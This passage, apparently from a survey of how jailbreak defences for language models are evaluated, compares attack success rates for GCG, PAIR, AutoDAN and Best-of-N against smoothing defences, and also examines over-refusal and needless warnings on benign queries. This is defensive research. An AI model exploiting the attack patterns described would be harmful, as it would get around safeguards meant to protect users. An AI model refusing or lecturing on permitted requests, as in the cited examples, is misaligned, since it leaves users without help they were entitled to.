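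The screening had removed the plain refusals, which are easy to label, and left the cases most likely to confuse a judge, so the result doesn't mean that the judges are wrong half the time in an ordinary test. But when a defence works well, the attack success rate depends on how those confusing cases are labelled.

An attack that makes many attempts can benefit from a judge's mistakes even if it wasn't designed to. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the study, randomly changes characters in a request, much as SmoothLLM does. It can try up to 10,000 versions and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.5% in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and nearly 100% in 10,000.

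*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the reported attack success rate by the judge's precision, meaning the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. This removes false alarms but leaves out missed harm. If r is the reported rate, p the precision, and m the share of unflagged responses that are harmful, the true rate is

$$rp + (1-r)m.$$

Suppose the judge flags 2% of responses as harmful in a test of a strong defence. If half of the flagged responses are really harmful, and 2% of the others are too, the precision correction gives a rate of 1%, but the true rate is about 3%. The miss rate, m, can't be estimated from the study because people labelled only the responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. Evaluators of a strong defence therefore also have to read some of the apparent refusals.

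Combining several judges hasn't solved the problem either. The group of judges chosen for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) had the best balance of errors among the groups tested, yet it passed 16.4% of harmful responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If those rates applied to every response, a defence that cut the true rate of harmful responses from 10% to 1% would appear to cut it from about 42% to 38%. (Plain refusals are probably easier to judge, so the distortion in most tests should be smaller.)

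The benchmark therefore grades systems relative to a fixed reference scored by the same judges, and comes with a warning against treating the absolute rates as precise. This works as long as the judges make similar mistakes on the system being tested and the reference. That assumption is doubtful for a voting defence, because the user receives a response to an altered prompt, and that response may be confused or only partly relevant in ways that the undefended model's responses are not.

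Two reasonable judges can give very different compliance rates for the same responses. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label 35,005 responses to harmful requests as refusal, partial help or compliance. They agreed on 89.1% of the responses, but most of those were refusals. Of the 3,453 responses that at least one judge labelled as compliance, both labelled only 41% that way. The compliance rate is 5.6% by Llama's labels and 8.3% by Claude's. If partial help also counts as a failure, the rates are 13.0% and 19.6%. The difference between two published defences is often smaller than these differences between judges.

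### Repeating the same prompt

A model usually chooses each token partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. The temperature setting controls the amount of randomness. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token.

Larsen measured how often this changes the outcome, using 876 plain harmful requests and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, with a different random seed for each run. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model.

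| Temperature | Requests with a changed label in five runs, average of four models | One response matches the majority of five, Llama 3.1 8B | Majority of three matches the majority of five, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 13.9% | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 19.4% | 90.3% | 94.8% |

When Larsen pooled the temperatures, a single response from Llama 3.1 8B had the same label as the majority of all 20 in 92.5% of cases. This slightly overstates the agreement, because the single response is also one of the 20. Some of the changes in label come from the judge, not the model. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 of the requests, but for 9 of these requests Claude, the judge, gave the identical responses different labels.

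A test with one response per request can therefore mislabel some requests even when its overall rate is about right. The results also show what a defence can gain by sampling several responses to the unaltered prompt and taking a vote.

On Llama 3.1 8B, 68% of the requests got the same label all 20 times, so a vote would have changed nothing for them. For another 17.7%, 16 to 19 of the 20 labels agreed. A vote helps most with these requests, provided that the majority is for refusing. The other 14.3% were more evenly split. Requests for copyrighted text were especially unstable, and the model complied with them 45.9% of the time, so a vote could easily favour answering.

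When the model usually refuses a request, voting over repeated responses makes it harder to get an answer by trying again. If the model complies in 20% of its responses, a user who tries ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one answer. If each attempt instead triggers a vote over ten responses, and at least six must comply for the user to get an answer, that chance falls to about 6%. If the model complies half the time, the vote hardly helps, and the user still has a 99% chance of getting at least one answer in ten attempts.

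At temperature 0, a vote over repeated runs of the same prompt mostly counts the same response several times. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text in all five runs for 73.4% of the requests, and small differences in the hardware's calculations probably account for most of the variation in the others. Larsen didn't test jailbreaks, but a jailbreak that works nearly every time would also win such a vote, because repeating the prompt doesn't change its wording.

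### How much a small test can show

If an attack succeeds in none of n independent cases, the highest true rate that is still plausible at the one-sided 95% level is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If an attack fails on all 50 requests in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 5.8%, because an attack with that true rate would still fail on all 50 requests 5% of the time. GCG failed on all 50 requests in Mia and colleagues' test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so its true success rate there could still be 5%. With the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, the limit is 3.0%. An evaluator needs about 300 requests without a success to support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

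Comparing two defences takes even more data. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10 of 50 requests (20%) against one defence and 14 of 50 (28%) against another. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 points in favour of the second defence to 25 points in favour of the first. An evaluator would need about 450 requests for each defence to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

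Testing both defences on the same requests helps because the evaluator can look only at the requests where the results differ. In the most favourable case, the first defence's 10 failures are all among the second's 14, leaving four requests on which only the second fails. Even if the defences were equally good, four differences would all favour the same defence one time in eight. At least six differences, all favouring the same defence, would be needed to pass the usual 5% test.

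Repeated runs don't replace additional requests. Fifty requests with five runs each give 250 responses, but the responses to one request tend to agree. If their correlation is 0.8, the 250 responses give about as much information as 60 independent ones. Repeated runs are still useful because they show whether a 20% success rate comes from a few requests that always get through or many that occasionally do.

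These limits all hold only if the judge is right and the test requests resemble the ones the defence will face. If changing the judge can shift the rate by ten points, a two-point margin of error greatly understates the uncertainty.

### How serious a jailbreak is

Every harmful response has equal weight in an attack success rate. If one defence lets through five requests for insults out of 100 requests, and another lets through five requests for working attacks on hospital computers out of 100, both have a rate of 5%. The rate can also include responses that would be useless to an attacker. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the labellers marked a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice.

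In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft framework for rating jailbreaks by severity. It covers cybersecurity only. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it, each jailbreak gets a score from 0 to 3 on four components:

- Capability gain measures how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do with other tools. A score of 3 means that the model performs about as well as one without safeguards.
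- Capability scope measures how many kinds of attack it unlocks. A jailbreak that works for only one action or target scores 0.
- Ease of deployment is 0 if an expert has to guide the model throughout, and 3 if a novice can run an automated attack with little effort.
- Ease of discovery is 0 if finding the technique takes a great deal of money or special access, and 3 if anyone can look it up.

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how much the other components can change it. A jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic may add no capability, because attackers can already buy that service. The baseline for measuring this gain also rises as other tools improve. In its own earlier draft scale, which has a similar structure, Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to discover the Log4Shell software flaw. This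 would have been serious in December 2021, but the same response today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

The Forum's framework is Version 1.0, and the Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026, according to Kumari in *Explained*. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum advises against relying on the framework before then. The framework rates a jailbreak technique, not a single response, so its ratings can't be used directly to weight an attack success rate.

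An evaluator can still apply the same reasoning to the attacks that get past a voting defence. A response to an altered copy may omit a step or contain broken code, so it is less useful to an attacker even though the judge labels it harmful. Anthropic's draft allows for this by lowering the capability-gain score when an attacker needs expertise to pick out the outputs that work. Until there is an agreed scale, the simplest remedy is to report attack success for each category of harm and have someone who knows the subject read the responses that got through.

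## Testing on benign queries

Most people who use a defended model never attempt a jailbreak. For them, a defence can only make the model refuse more often, answer worse or take longer. An evaluator has to measure these effects with a separate set of benign queries, and each of the usual benchmarks detects only some of them.

### Five ways to fail a benign user

Take the earlier request for a lower-case letter urging a friend to vote. A voting defence can fail the user in five ways:

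| Harm | Example | Test that detects it | Test that misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to write the letter | Borderline queries | Plain multiple-choice questions |
| Answer to a garbled or reworded request | The user gets a text message, or advice on writing letters | Reading the answer beside the original query | A count of refusals |
| Lost constraint | The letter has capitals | Instructions that a program can check | A count of refusals |
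| Needless warning | The letter opens with a paragraph on election law | Reading, with a separate label for warnings | A count of refusals |
| Delay | The letter takes 30 seconds to appear | Timing | Any test that scores only the text |

Needless warnings are easy to overlook because the model still answers. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from models without an added defence. In one, a user asked how to clean an old engine and used a word for grime that is also a racial slur. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, objected to the word before explaining what to look for. In the other, the response to a request for help with a literary analysis included a reminder that violent or frightening content must comply with the law. The paper defines over-refusal as failing to give a substantive answer, so the engine response would not count as over-refusal. A vote also has no effect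 on such warnings if its judge labels these responses as answers.

Evaluators also need a rule for deciding which warnings are needless. When a user asked how to "eliminate jobs" at their company, Gemma 3 4B refused. With TERM, a defence that adjusts the model's internal states as it generates text, the model answered but began with the ethical, legal and reputational risks. Dang and colleagues treat this as responsible guidance, but a manager who has already consulted a lawyer might find it needless. One workable rule is to count a warning as needless unless it could change what a reasonable user does next.

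Delay is easy to measure, but an average can hide the slowest responses. Mai, Hong and colleagues (2025) found in *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* that SmoothLLM added 0.83 seconds on average with only two altered copies. A defence with ten copies has to wait for the slowest of ten responses. If each response has a 5% chance of taking longer than 20 seconds, at least one of the ten will do so about 40% of the time. Chat programs usually display an answer as the model writes it, but a voting defence can't display anything until it has judged the responses. An evaluator should therefore record the time until the first word appears as well as the total time.

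### Multiple-choice accuracy

Jailbreak test sets contain only harmful requests, so Robey and colleagues took their benign queries from standard benchmarks. In PIQA, the model chooses which of two methods would achieve an everyday physical goal, and in OpenBookQA it answers elementary science questions with four options. The table gives accuracy in percent for SmoothLLM with 20 copies of each query and 5% of the characters changed in each copy.

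| Model and alteration | PIQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no defence | 76.7 | 33.8 |
| Llama 2, patch | 70.3 | 25.6 |
| Llama 2, swap | 64.3 | 24.8 |
| Vicuna, no defence | 77.4 | 33.1 |
| Vicuna, patch | 71.9 | 25.8 |
| Vicuna, swap | 66.1 | 23.2 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 25 |

Robey and colleagues highlight the PIQA results for patches, which lowered each model's score by about six points. Swaps, which worked best against GCG in their tests, lowered scores by 11 to 12 points. Since guessing scores 50%, swaps removed almost half of Llama 2's advantage over guessing.

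A benchmark can show how much a defence harms benign answers only if the undefended model does well on it. On OpenBookQA, the undefended models scored less than nine points above guessing, and SmoothLLM removed nearly all of that margin. The defended and undefended scores are therefore close only in points, though Robey and colleagues describe them as particularly close. A third benchmark, ToxiGen, tests whether a model can tell if a statement about a minority group is toxic. The undefended models scored 51.6% and 52.9%, barely better than guessing, so ToxiGen couldn't have detected much damage from any defence.

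With patches, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA rose from 58.0% for two copies to 70.3% for 20, though extra copies shouldn't make a randomly chosen answer more accurate. Robey and colleagues attribute such gains to a better estimate of the majority vote, which suggests that the test took a majority over the chosen options. If so, accuracy for a chat user, who receives a single response, would be closer to the two-copy figure.

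Multiple-choice questions can reveal that an alteration has changed a question's meaning. But the model only picks an option, so these questions don't test whether it can still write a complete explanation or keep to a word limit.

### Checkable instructions

InstructionFollow (IFEval) tests whether responses meet constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum length or the absence of commas. Its instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints met, and its prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint. If every prompt has three constraints and the model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, the instruction-level score is 90% but the prompt-level score is 73%. Prompt-level accuracy is closer to what a user experiences, since a letter of the right length in the wrong format still has to be redone.

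Defences that alter the prompt can easily lower scores on this benchmark, because a constraint often depends on one or two words. Robey and colleagues found that, with ten copies, both scores fell roughly linearly as the percentage of changed characters rose. They consider the loss manageable when up to 5% of characters are changed, but in a later test by Hase and colleagues, SmoothLLM roughly halved Vicuna-13B's score.

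A program can't check whether the content is true or useful, so a lower-case letter that urges a friend to stay at home on election day would pass. IFEval scores therefore measure lost constraints well, but they are a poor guide to other effects on the answers.

### Win rates

AlpacaEval's pairwise comparisons cover open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. If the reference answers come from the undefended model, a win rate of 50% means the defence made no overall difference.

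The win rate combines refusals with poor answers. Suppose the defended model refuses a share r of the requests and always loses those comparisons. If it wins a share w of the rest, its win rate is

$$W = (1-r)\,w.$$

A win rate of 40% could mean that the model refuses a fifth of the requests and answers the rest as well as before (r = 0.2, w = 0.5), or that it refuses nothing but writes worse answers (r = 0, w = 0.4). An evaluator can tell these cases apart by also counting refusals.

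Results from Dang and colleagues show how far the two measures can diverge. They compared TERM with other defences on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024. None of the defences in the table uses a vote. ROSE and Self-CD choose each word by contrasting the model's predictions under two prompts, while the others adjust the model's internal states. Both columns are percentages, and the first is the average for two sets of borderline queries, XSTest and OKTest.

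| Defence on Llama-3.1-8B | Borderline queries refused | AlpacaEval win rate against the undefended model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 50.0 |
| Self-CD | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| ROSE | 9.5 | 2.8 |
| Surgical | 17.6 | 47.3 |
| InferAligner | 19.5 | 47.2 |
| TERM | 1.4 | 50.5 |

With Self-CD, the model refused hardly any more borderline queries than before, yet it lost nearly every comparison. Its win rates were so low that the implementation may have been faulty, but counting refusals would not have revealed this. With Surgical and InferAligner, the model answered general requests almost as well as before but refused more than three times as many borderline queries.

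A win rate may also not show factual errors. With TERM, Qwen2.5-7B won 51.9% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, but its accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 mathematics problems fell from 91.1% to 87.3%, which is about 50 more wrong answers. Its score on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU hardly changed, so that test would not have shown the loss either.

### Borderline queries

XSTest has 250 benign prompts worded like unsafe ones, and OKTest has 300 that may trigger a refusal for superficial reasons. OR-Bench-Hard is much harder, as shown by how often Llama 3 refused its prompts in the NeuroArmor tests even without a defence. Over-refusal rates are therefore hard to interpret unless the test set is named.

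High accuracy on plain questions is weak evidence about borderline ones, because altering a borderline question is more likely to cause a refusal. A model is very unlikely to refuse a question about the boiling point of water, even if a few letters are wrong, so the alteration can only make the question harder to understand. With a question about killing a wasps' nest, the model may already be close to refusing, and losing the word "wasps" could be enough to make it refuse.

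Mai and colleagues tested seven defences on both plain and borderline benign queries. They used seven models from 2023 and 2024, though they didn't test every defence on every model. The plain queries were 570 questions from MMLU, ten from each of its 57 subjects. To imitate ordinary use, they removed the worked examples that usually come with the questions, and asked the model to analyse each option and give its answer in a set format. The borderline queries were 500 prompts from PHTest, a collection of benign requests that look harmful, such as "how to kill a mosquito". The table gives their results for SmoothLLM, in percent.

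| Model | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, SmoothLLM | Borderline refused, undefended | Borderline refused, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 54 | 54 | 5 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 18 | 18 | 7 | 10 |
| Vicuna 7B | 48 | 47 | 11 | 29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 31 | 31 | 46 | 60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66 | 65 | 19 | 36 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65 | 65 | 8 | 15 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77 | 77 | 9 | 12 |

With SmoothLLM, accuracy never fell by more than one point, but refusals rose on every model, from an average of 15% to 24%. The accuracy figures alone therefore understate its effect on benign queries.

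The accuracy figures are probably too favourable. Mai and colleagues gave the model the original prompt as well as two copies with 10% of the characters changed. They evaluated all the responses together but did not explain how they combined them. When Robey and colleagues used two copies with only 5% of the characters swapped, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA fell from 76.7% to 55.1%. The benchmarks differ, but changing more characters should not have left accuracy almost unchanged. The response to the original prompt, which a deployed SmoothLLM never generates, most likely kept the score high.

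The refusal figures have two weaknesses. First, the judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was told to count a response as full compliance even if it was irrelevant or rejected the question for lacking a meaningful answer. A complaint that the text made no sense would therefore probably count as an answer, so the figures may understate the harm from garbled copies. Second, half of the borderline prompts were labelled "controversial" in PHTest, not "harmless". A model that refused all the controversial prompts and none of the harmless ones would have a false refusal rate of 50%, although many people might find that reasonable. Separate rates for the two halves would have been more informative.

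The other defences in the study show why testing on benign queries needs more than one measure. PAT, which adds an optimised safety text to the prompt, cut Llama 2's accuracy from 31% to 2% but barely changed its refusals of borderline queries, from 46% to 47%. CST, a fine-tuning method, lowered Llama 3's accuracy only from 66% to 62% but raised its refusals of borderline queries from 19% to 95%.

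Reading the responses can also change how a result is interpreted. Llama 2 refused 91% of the borderline queries when defended with ICD, which adds an example of a refused harmful request to the prompt. When Mai and colleagues read the responses, they found that the model was refusing the harmful request in the example, not the user's request. They also found that Mistral 7B v0.2's accuracy was worse than guessing largely because they counted answers in the wrong format as errors. The SafeUnlearn defence raised its accuracy to 50%, mainly by making the model follow the format more reliably.

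None of the seven defences paraphrases the prompt, so the study provides no evidence about SemanticSmooth or DR-Smoothing. The main problem with these two on benign queries may be that they drop a requirement or change a term in the prompt. Testing them with checkable instructions and reading the answers carefully is more likely to reveal such errors than counting refusals.

A defence's effect on borderline queries is harder to measure in newer models because they refuse so few of these queries to begin with. In Dang and colleagues' tests, undefended Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, refused 1.6% of XSTest, or four prompts. If a defence doubled that rate, it would add four refusals, too few to distinguish from chance. An evaluator of a recent model needs a larger set, or a harder one on which the undefended model refuses a fair number of queries but not most.

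### A paired protocol

A sound test gives the same queries to the defended and undefended models and compares the responses in pairs:

1. Collect plain questions, borderline queries, requests with checkable constraints, code, and long prompts. Keep each group large enough to report separately.
2. Run both models with the same settings, and run the undefended model a second time.
3. Label every response as a refusal, a partial refusal, a complaint about unclear text, an answer with a needless warning, or a plain answer. The labeller should see the original query and not know which system produced the response.
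4. Count the queries on which the label changed, in each direction.
5. Compare quality on the queries that both models answered. Use programs to check constraints and run code, and have people or a judge model compare the rest.
6. Record the time to the first word and to the end of the response, including the slowest 5% of cases.

Some labels change from one run to the next even without a defence, so the second undefended run gives a baseline for step 4. Only changes beyond that baseline are evidence that the defence has an effect.

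On Qwen3-14B, TERM removed the refusal for 9 of 550 benign prompts (1.64%) and introduced one for 33 (6.00%). Reporting only the net increase of 24 refusals would hide the cases where the defence helped users. Comparing responses to the same prompt with and without the defence also makes the test more sensitive. If changes were equally likely in either direction, a split as uneven as 33 to 9 would occur less than once in a thousand tests.

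Quality comparisons have to use only the queries that both the defended and undefended models answered, because the refused queries may be the difficult ones. Suppose an undefended model scores 9 out of 10 on easy queries and 5 on hard ones, with equal numbers of each, for an average of 7. A defence that refuses every hard query and leaves the easy answers unchanged would average 9 on the queries it answers, and would seem to have improved the model. On the queries that both models answered, each averages 9.

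Code and long prompts need their own groups because most of the benchmarks above use short questions in ordinary prose. If a defence swaps 5% of the characters, a 40-character line of code has about a 13% chance of staying unchanged. A user who asks for help finding a bug in a 30-line function of such lines would get a response based on a copy with about 60 new errors. In a 20-page contract, a patch of the same strength replaces the equivalent of a full page, so the response may read well but omit a clause that the user asked about. Answering the original prompt after the vote avoids both problems.

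### Same average, different harms

A hypothetical test has 60 plain questions, 20 borderline queries and 20 requests for code or strict formats. A judge scores each response from 0 to 10 and gives refusals a 0. The undefended model averages 8 in every group.

| | Undefended | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline queries refused | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Average score, plain questions | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
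| Average score, borderline queries | 8.0 | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| Average score, code and strict formats | 8.0 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| Average score on answered queries | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.72 |
| Overall average | 8.0 | 6.72 | 6.72 |

The two defences have the same overall average. Defence A does no harm except on borderline queries, most of which it refuses. This would be a serious fault in a service that answers questions about medicines. Defence B never refuses, but its answers are much worse for code and slightly worse for everything else. Its users may not notice, because they don't see the undefended model's answers.

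The remedies also differ. If both are voting defences, the operator of A could require more refusals before the vote blocks a query. That would not help B, which needs to alter the prompts less or answer the original prompt.

Published averages can hide the same kind of difference. Mai and colleagues combine accuracy, resistance to attack and the share of borderline queries answered into one index, and PAT and ICD both score 0.59 on it. Averaged over the seven models, PAT refused 30% of the borderline queries and ICD refused 38%. ICD's slightly higher accuracy and fewer successful attacks offset its additional refusals in the index.

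An overall average also depends on the mix of queries in the test. If only 2 of the 100 queries were borderline and 78 were plain, defence A would average 7.87 and defence B would still average 6.72.

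## Weighing fewer jailbreaks against worse answers

Choosing between defences that have been tested on harmful and benign queries is easy if one is better on every measure. More often, a defence that stops more attacks also worsens more answers to benign queries, and the right choice depends on how much harm a successful attack does compared with a worse answer.

### When one defence beats another

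Defence A beats defence B outright if it does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. If A stops more attacks but leads to worse answers, choosing between them involves a trade-off.

Ji and colleagues compared SemanticSmooth with other defences on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, using static attacks. SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth each used ten copies of the prompt, and SmoothLLM changed 10% of the characters in each copy. The benign queries were the InstructionFollow prompts and 200 prompts from AlpacaEval, where answers were compared with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table gives some results for Vicuna-13B, in percent. The first three columns are attack success rates.

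| Defence on Vicuna-13B | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | InstructionFollow | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 46.8 | 86.9 |
| SmoothLLM, swap | 0 | 46 | 56 | 18.7 | 58.7 |
| Erase-and-check | 0 | 10 | 2 | 22.9 | 62.8 |
| ICD (examples of refusals) | 8 | 24 | 48 | 38.4 | 79.3 |
| SemanticSmooth, spelling only | 14 | 52 | 50 | 42.9 | 81.9 |
| SemanticSmooth, paraphrase only | 12 | 40 | 52 | 40.7 | 76.0 |
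| SemanticSmooth, summary only | 4 | 28 | 28 | 29.1 | 63.1 |
| SemanticSmooth, random rewrites | 8 | 44 | 44 | 30.7 | 68.2 |
| SemanticSmooth, learned policy | 2 | 20 | 26 | 44.2 | 84.4 |

Moving from spelling to paraphrase to summary stops more PAIR attacks at each step, but the model follows fewer instructions on InstructionFollow. The learned policy, which chooses a rewrite for each prompt, beats all three single rewrites outright, and also beats ICD and choosing rewrites at random. It does far better than SmoothLLM on everything except GCG, where SmoothLLM leads by one request out of 50.

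Erase-and-check stopped more attacks than the learned policy but followed only about half as many instructions, so neither is better on both measures.

The erase-and-check scores also look too low, as they did in the tests by Lin and colleagues. Ji and colleagues report that erase-and-check wrongly flagged 17.5% of the InstructionFollow prompts on Vicuna, which should have lowered the score by at most 17.5 points, but the score fell by 23.9. On GPT-3.5 it flagged only 3.1% of the prompts, yet the score fell by 12.7 points. Something besides mistaken refusals must have lowered these scores, so the true trade-off may be less severe.

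The policy had an advantage on GCG, PAIR and InstructionFollow because Ji and colleagues trained it on 50 prompts from each, though they tested it on different ones. AutoDAN and AlpacaEval are fairer tests because neither was used in training, and the policy did well on both. On AutoDAN, however, it let through 13 attacks, compared with 14 for summarising alone, so its main advantage over summarising was in the benign answers.

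This is because the policy mostly chose summaries and Markdown for attacks, and spelling or verb-tense changes for benign prompts. In effect, it had learned to recognise likely attacks and use the damaging rewrites mainly on them. Neither benign test set consists of borderline queries, so the results don't show how often the policy mistakes a harmless question for an attack.

The policy's cost also varied by model. On Llama 2 it cut PAIR's success rate from 86% to 24%, but InstructionFollow accuracy fell by 13.6 points, from 44.7% to 31.1%. Llama 2 may simply be poor at rewriting prompts, since correcting the spelling alone lowered its score to 29.7%. On GPT-3.5 the loss was only 2.1 points. There, ICD performed about as well as the policy:

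| Defence on GPT-3.5 | PAIR | AutoDAN | InstructionFollow | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticSmooth, learned policy | 28 | 0 | 58.7 | 90.3 |
| ICD | 30 | 0 | 56.9 | 91.2 |

ICD needs one response per query, whereas SemanticSmooth needs ten rewrites and ten responses. An operator of GPT-3.5 who takes this extra computation into account would have little reason to choose SemanticSmooth on these results.

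### Refusing more, or refusing the right requests

A defence can stop more attacks by making the model refuse harmful and benign requests alike more often, or by making it better at telling them apart. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the first effect a safety shift and the second harmfulness discrimination. The paper's main tests used LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023, so the results may not carry over to text-only chat models.

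To measure the two effects, they asked the model whether it would refuse each query and recorded the probability p(x) that it gave to refusing. If p_δ(x) is the same probability with defence δ in place, the mean shift for a set of queries is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p_\delta(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[p(x)\big].$$

They calculated this separately for harmful and benign queries. They also measured how far apart the two sets' distributions of refusal probabilities were, and how much the defence changed that distance. A safety shift raises the average refusal probability for both sets without necessarily moving the distributions apart, while harmfulness discrimination moves them apart.

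A safety shift can stop a model from answering harmful queries without making it refuse benign ones. Suppose a model gives every harmful query a refusal probability of 0.3 and every benign one 0.1, and refuses whenever the probability is at least 0.5. A defence that adds 0.3 to both probabilities makes the model refuse every harmful query and still answer every benign one. Adding another 0.1 would make it refuse the benign queries too.

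In one test, Long and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA on VLGuard, a dataset that emphasises refusals. The model blocked 100% of harmful queries, up from 6%, but answered only 9% of benign ones, down from 98%. When they added 5,000 general instructions to the training data, it blocked 97% of harmful queries and answered 43% of benign ones.

Safety reminders in the system prompt also produced a safety shift, while rewriting the query improved discrimination. The rewrites included adding a caption for the image and asking the model to analyse the user's intention. In actual responses, the gains from rewriting were small and inconsistent. On MOSSBench, a set that includes benign queries likely to trigger a refusal, captions raised the share of harmful queries the smaller LLaVA blocked from 14% to 21%, and it answered slightly more benign ones. With captions, the larger 13-billion-parameter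 LLaVA blocked fewer harmful queries and answered fewer benign ones.

Combining the two kinds of defence worked better. On another benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, a safety reminder raised the smaller model's block rate from 6% to 12%, and intention analysis raised it only to 7%. Together they raised it to 36%, and the model still answered 97% of benign queries.

Randomly swapping or inserting characters had little effect. Long and colleagues explain that this kind of defence targets attacks that rely on deliberately added noise, such as GCG suffixes, and their test queries contained no such noise. So the result doesn't contradict SmoothLLM's success against GCG.

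In a text-only test, an evaluator can check whether a defence distinguishes attacks from benign queries by comparing it with random refusal. A system that refuses a random quarter of all prompts blocks a quarter of the attacks that would have succeeded and loses a quarter of its correct benign answers. A useful defence should block a larger share of successful attacks than the share of correct benign answers it loses.

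By this standard, SmoothLLM's results on Vicuna-13B are mixed. A system would have to refuse 54% of prompts at random to cut PAIR's success rate from 100% to 46%, which would leave its InstructionFollow accuracy at 21.5%, compared with SmoothLLM's 18.7%. But random refusal would do much worse on AlpacaEval, with a win rate of about 40% against SmoothLLM's 58.7%. SmoothLLM's answers often missed specific requirements, but the judge still rated them well. SmoothLLM is far better than random refusal against GCG, because random refusal could cut GCG's success rate to 0% only by refusing every prompt.

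### DR-Smoothing's comparison

In 2026, Lin and colleagues compared DR-Smoothing with SmoothLLM, SemanticSmooth and two other defences on Vicuna-7B, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024. One of the attacks they used, AutoDAN-Turbo, collects and reuses jailbreak strategies that have worked. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5, in percent.

| Defence on Qwen2.5-7B | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | InstructionFollow |
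|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 32 | 60 | 61.6 |
| Perplexity filter | 0 | 32 | 60 | 61.0 |
| Erase-and-check | 10.3 | 6 | 34 | 34.4 |
| SmoothLLM | 12.0 | 24 | 53 | 31.3 |
| SemanticSmooth, random rewrites | 7.4 | 26 | 52 | 42.5 |
| SemanticSmooth, learned policy | 2.4 | 14 | 46 | 56.2 |
| DR-Smoothing, random rewrites | 3.1 | 20 | 52 | 52.4 |
| DR-Smoothing, learned policy | 1.0 | 10 | 38 | 58.0 |

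SmoothLLM did worse than random refusal here. It cut PAIR's success rate by a quarter and InstructionFollow accuracy by about half. Refusing a random quarter of prompts would have had the same effect on PAIR and left accuracy at about 46%. Random refusal would also have done better against the other two attacks. For example, it could have reduced GCG's success rate to 12.0%, as SmoothLLM did, and kept accuracy at 38%.

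DR-Smoothing with a learned policy beat SmoothLLM outright on all four models. It also matched or beat SemanticSmooth's learned policy on every measure, though often by only a few points. Such a consistent lead is more convincing than any single difference, but Lin and colleagues were testing their own defence, and none of the later independent tests below included it.

The choice of attacks can change which defence performs best. If GCG were the only threat, the perplexity filter would beat DR-Smoothing on Qwen2.5, with 0% attack success, only a 0.6-point loss in accuracy and no extra responses. But the filter gave no protection against the other two attacks.

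Something other than the repair step may explain DR-Smoothing's better answers to benign queries, although Lin and colleagues credit that step. With random rewrites, accuracy was 52.4% for DR-Smoothing and 42.5% for SemanticSmooth, even though both defences use the same kinds of rewrite and damaging a benign prompt first shouldn't help the rewritten copy keep its instructions.

DR-Smoothing probably does better than both older defences on benign prompts because its formula returns an answer to the original question, not to an altered copy. If the tests followed the formula, much of the advantage came from that rule, and SemanticSmooth could get the same benefit from the rule without adding any disruption. A fair comparison would give all three defences the same rule and score the text the user receives, for both attacks and benign prompts.

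PAIR's success rate against undefended Llama 2 was 86% in Ji and colleagues' tests but 12% in Lin and colleagues', so reductions in attack success can't be compared directly across papers.

### Independent tests in 2026

Mia and colleagues compared defences in September 2026, none of them their own. They tested SmoothLLM, erase-and-check and two related methods, Paraphrase and PARDEN. They didn't test DR-Smoothing or SemanticSmooth, although their survey lists SemanticSmooth. Paraphrase rewrites the prompt but takes no vote. PARDEN asks the model to repeat its own answer and treats a failure to do so as a sign of a jailbreak.

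The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percent except for the times. "Direct" is the share of plain harmful XSTest requests that got harmful help, and "jailbreaks" is the average success rate of nine attacks. The usefulness score averages relevance, quality and helpfulness on benign XSTest prompts. SafeProbing, which checks during generation for signs that the model has detected an unsafe request, isn't a consistency defence.

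| Defence on Llama-3.1-8B | Direct | Jailbreaks | Over-refusal | XSTest accuracy | Usefulness | Seconds per query |
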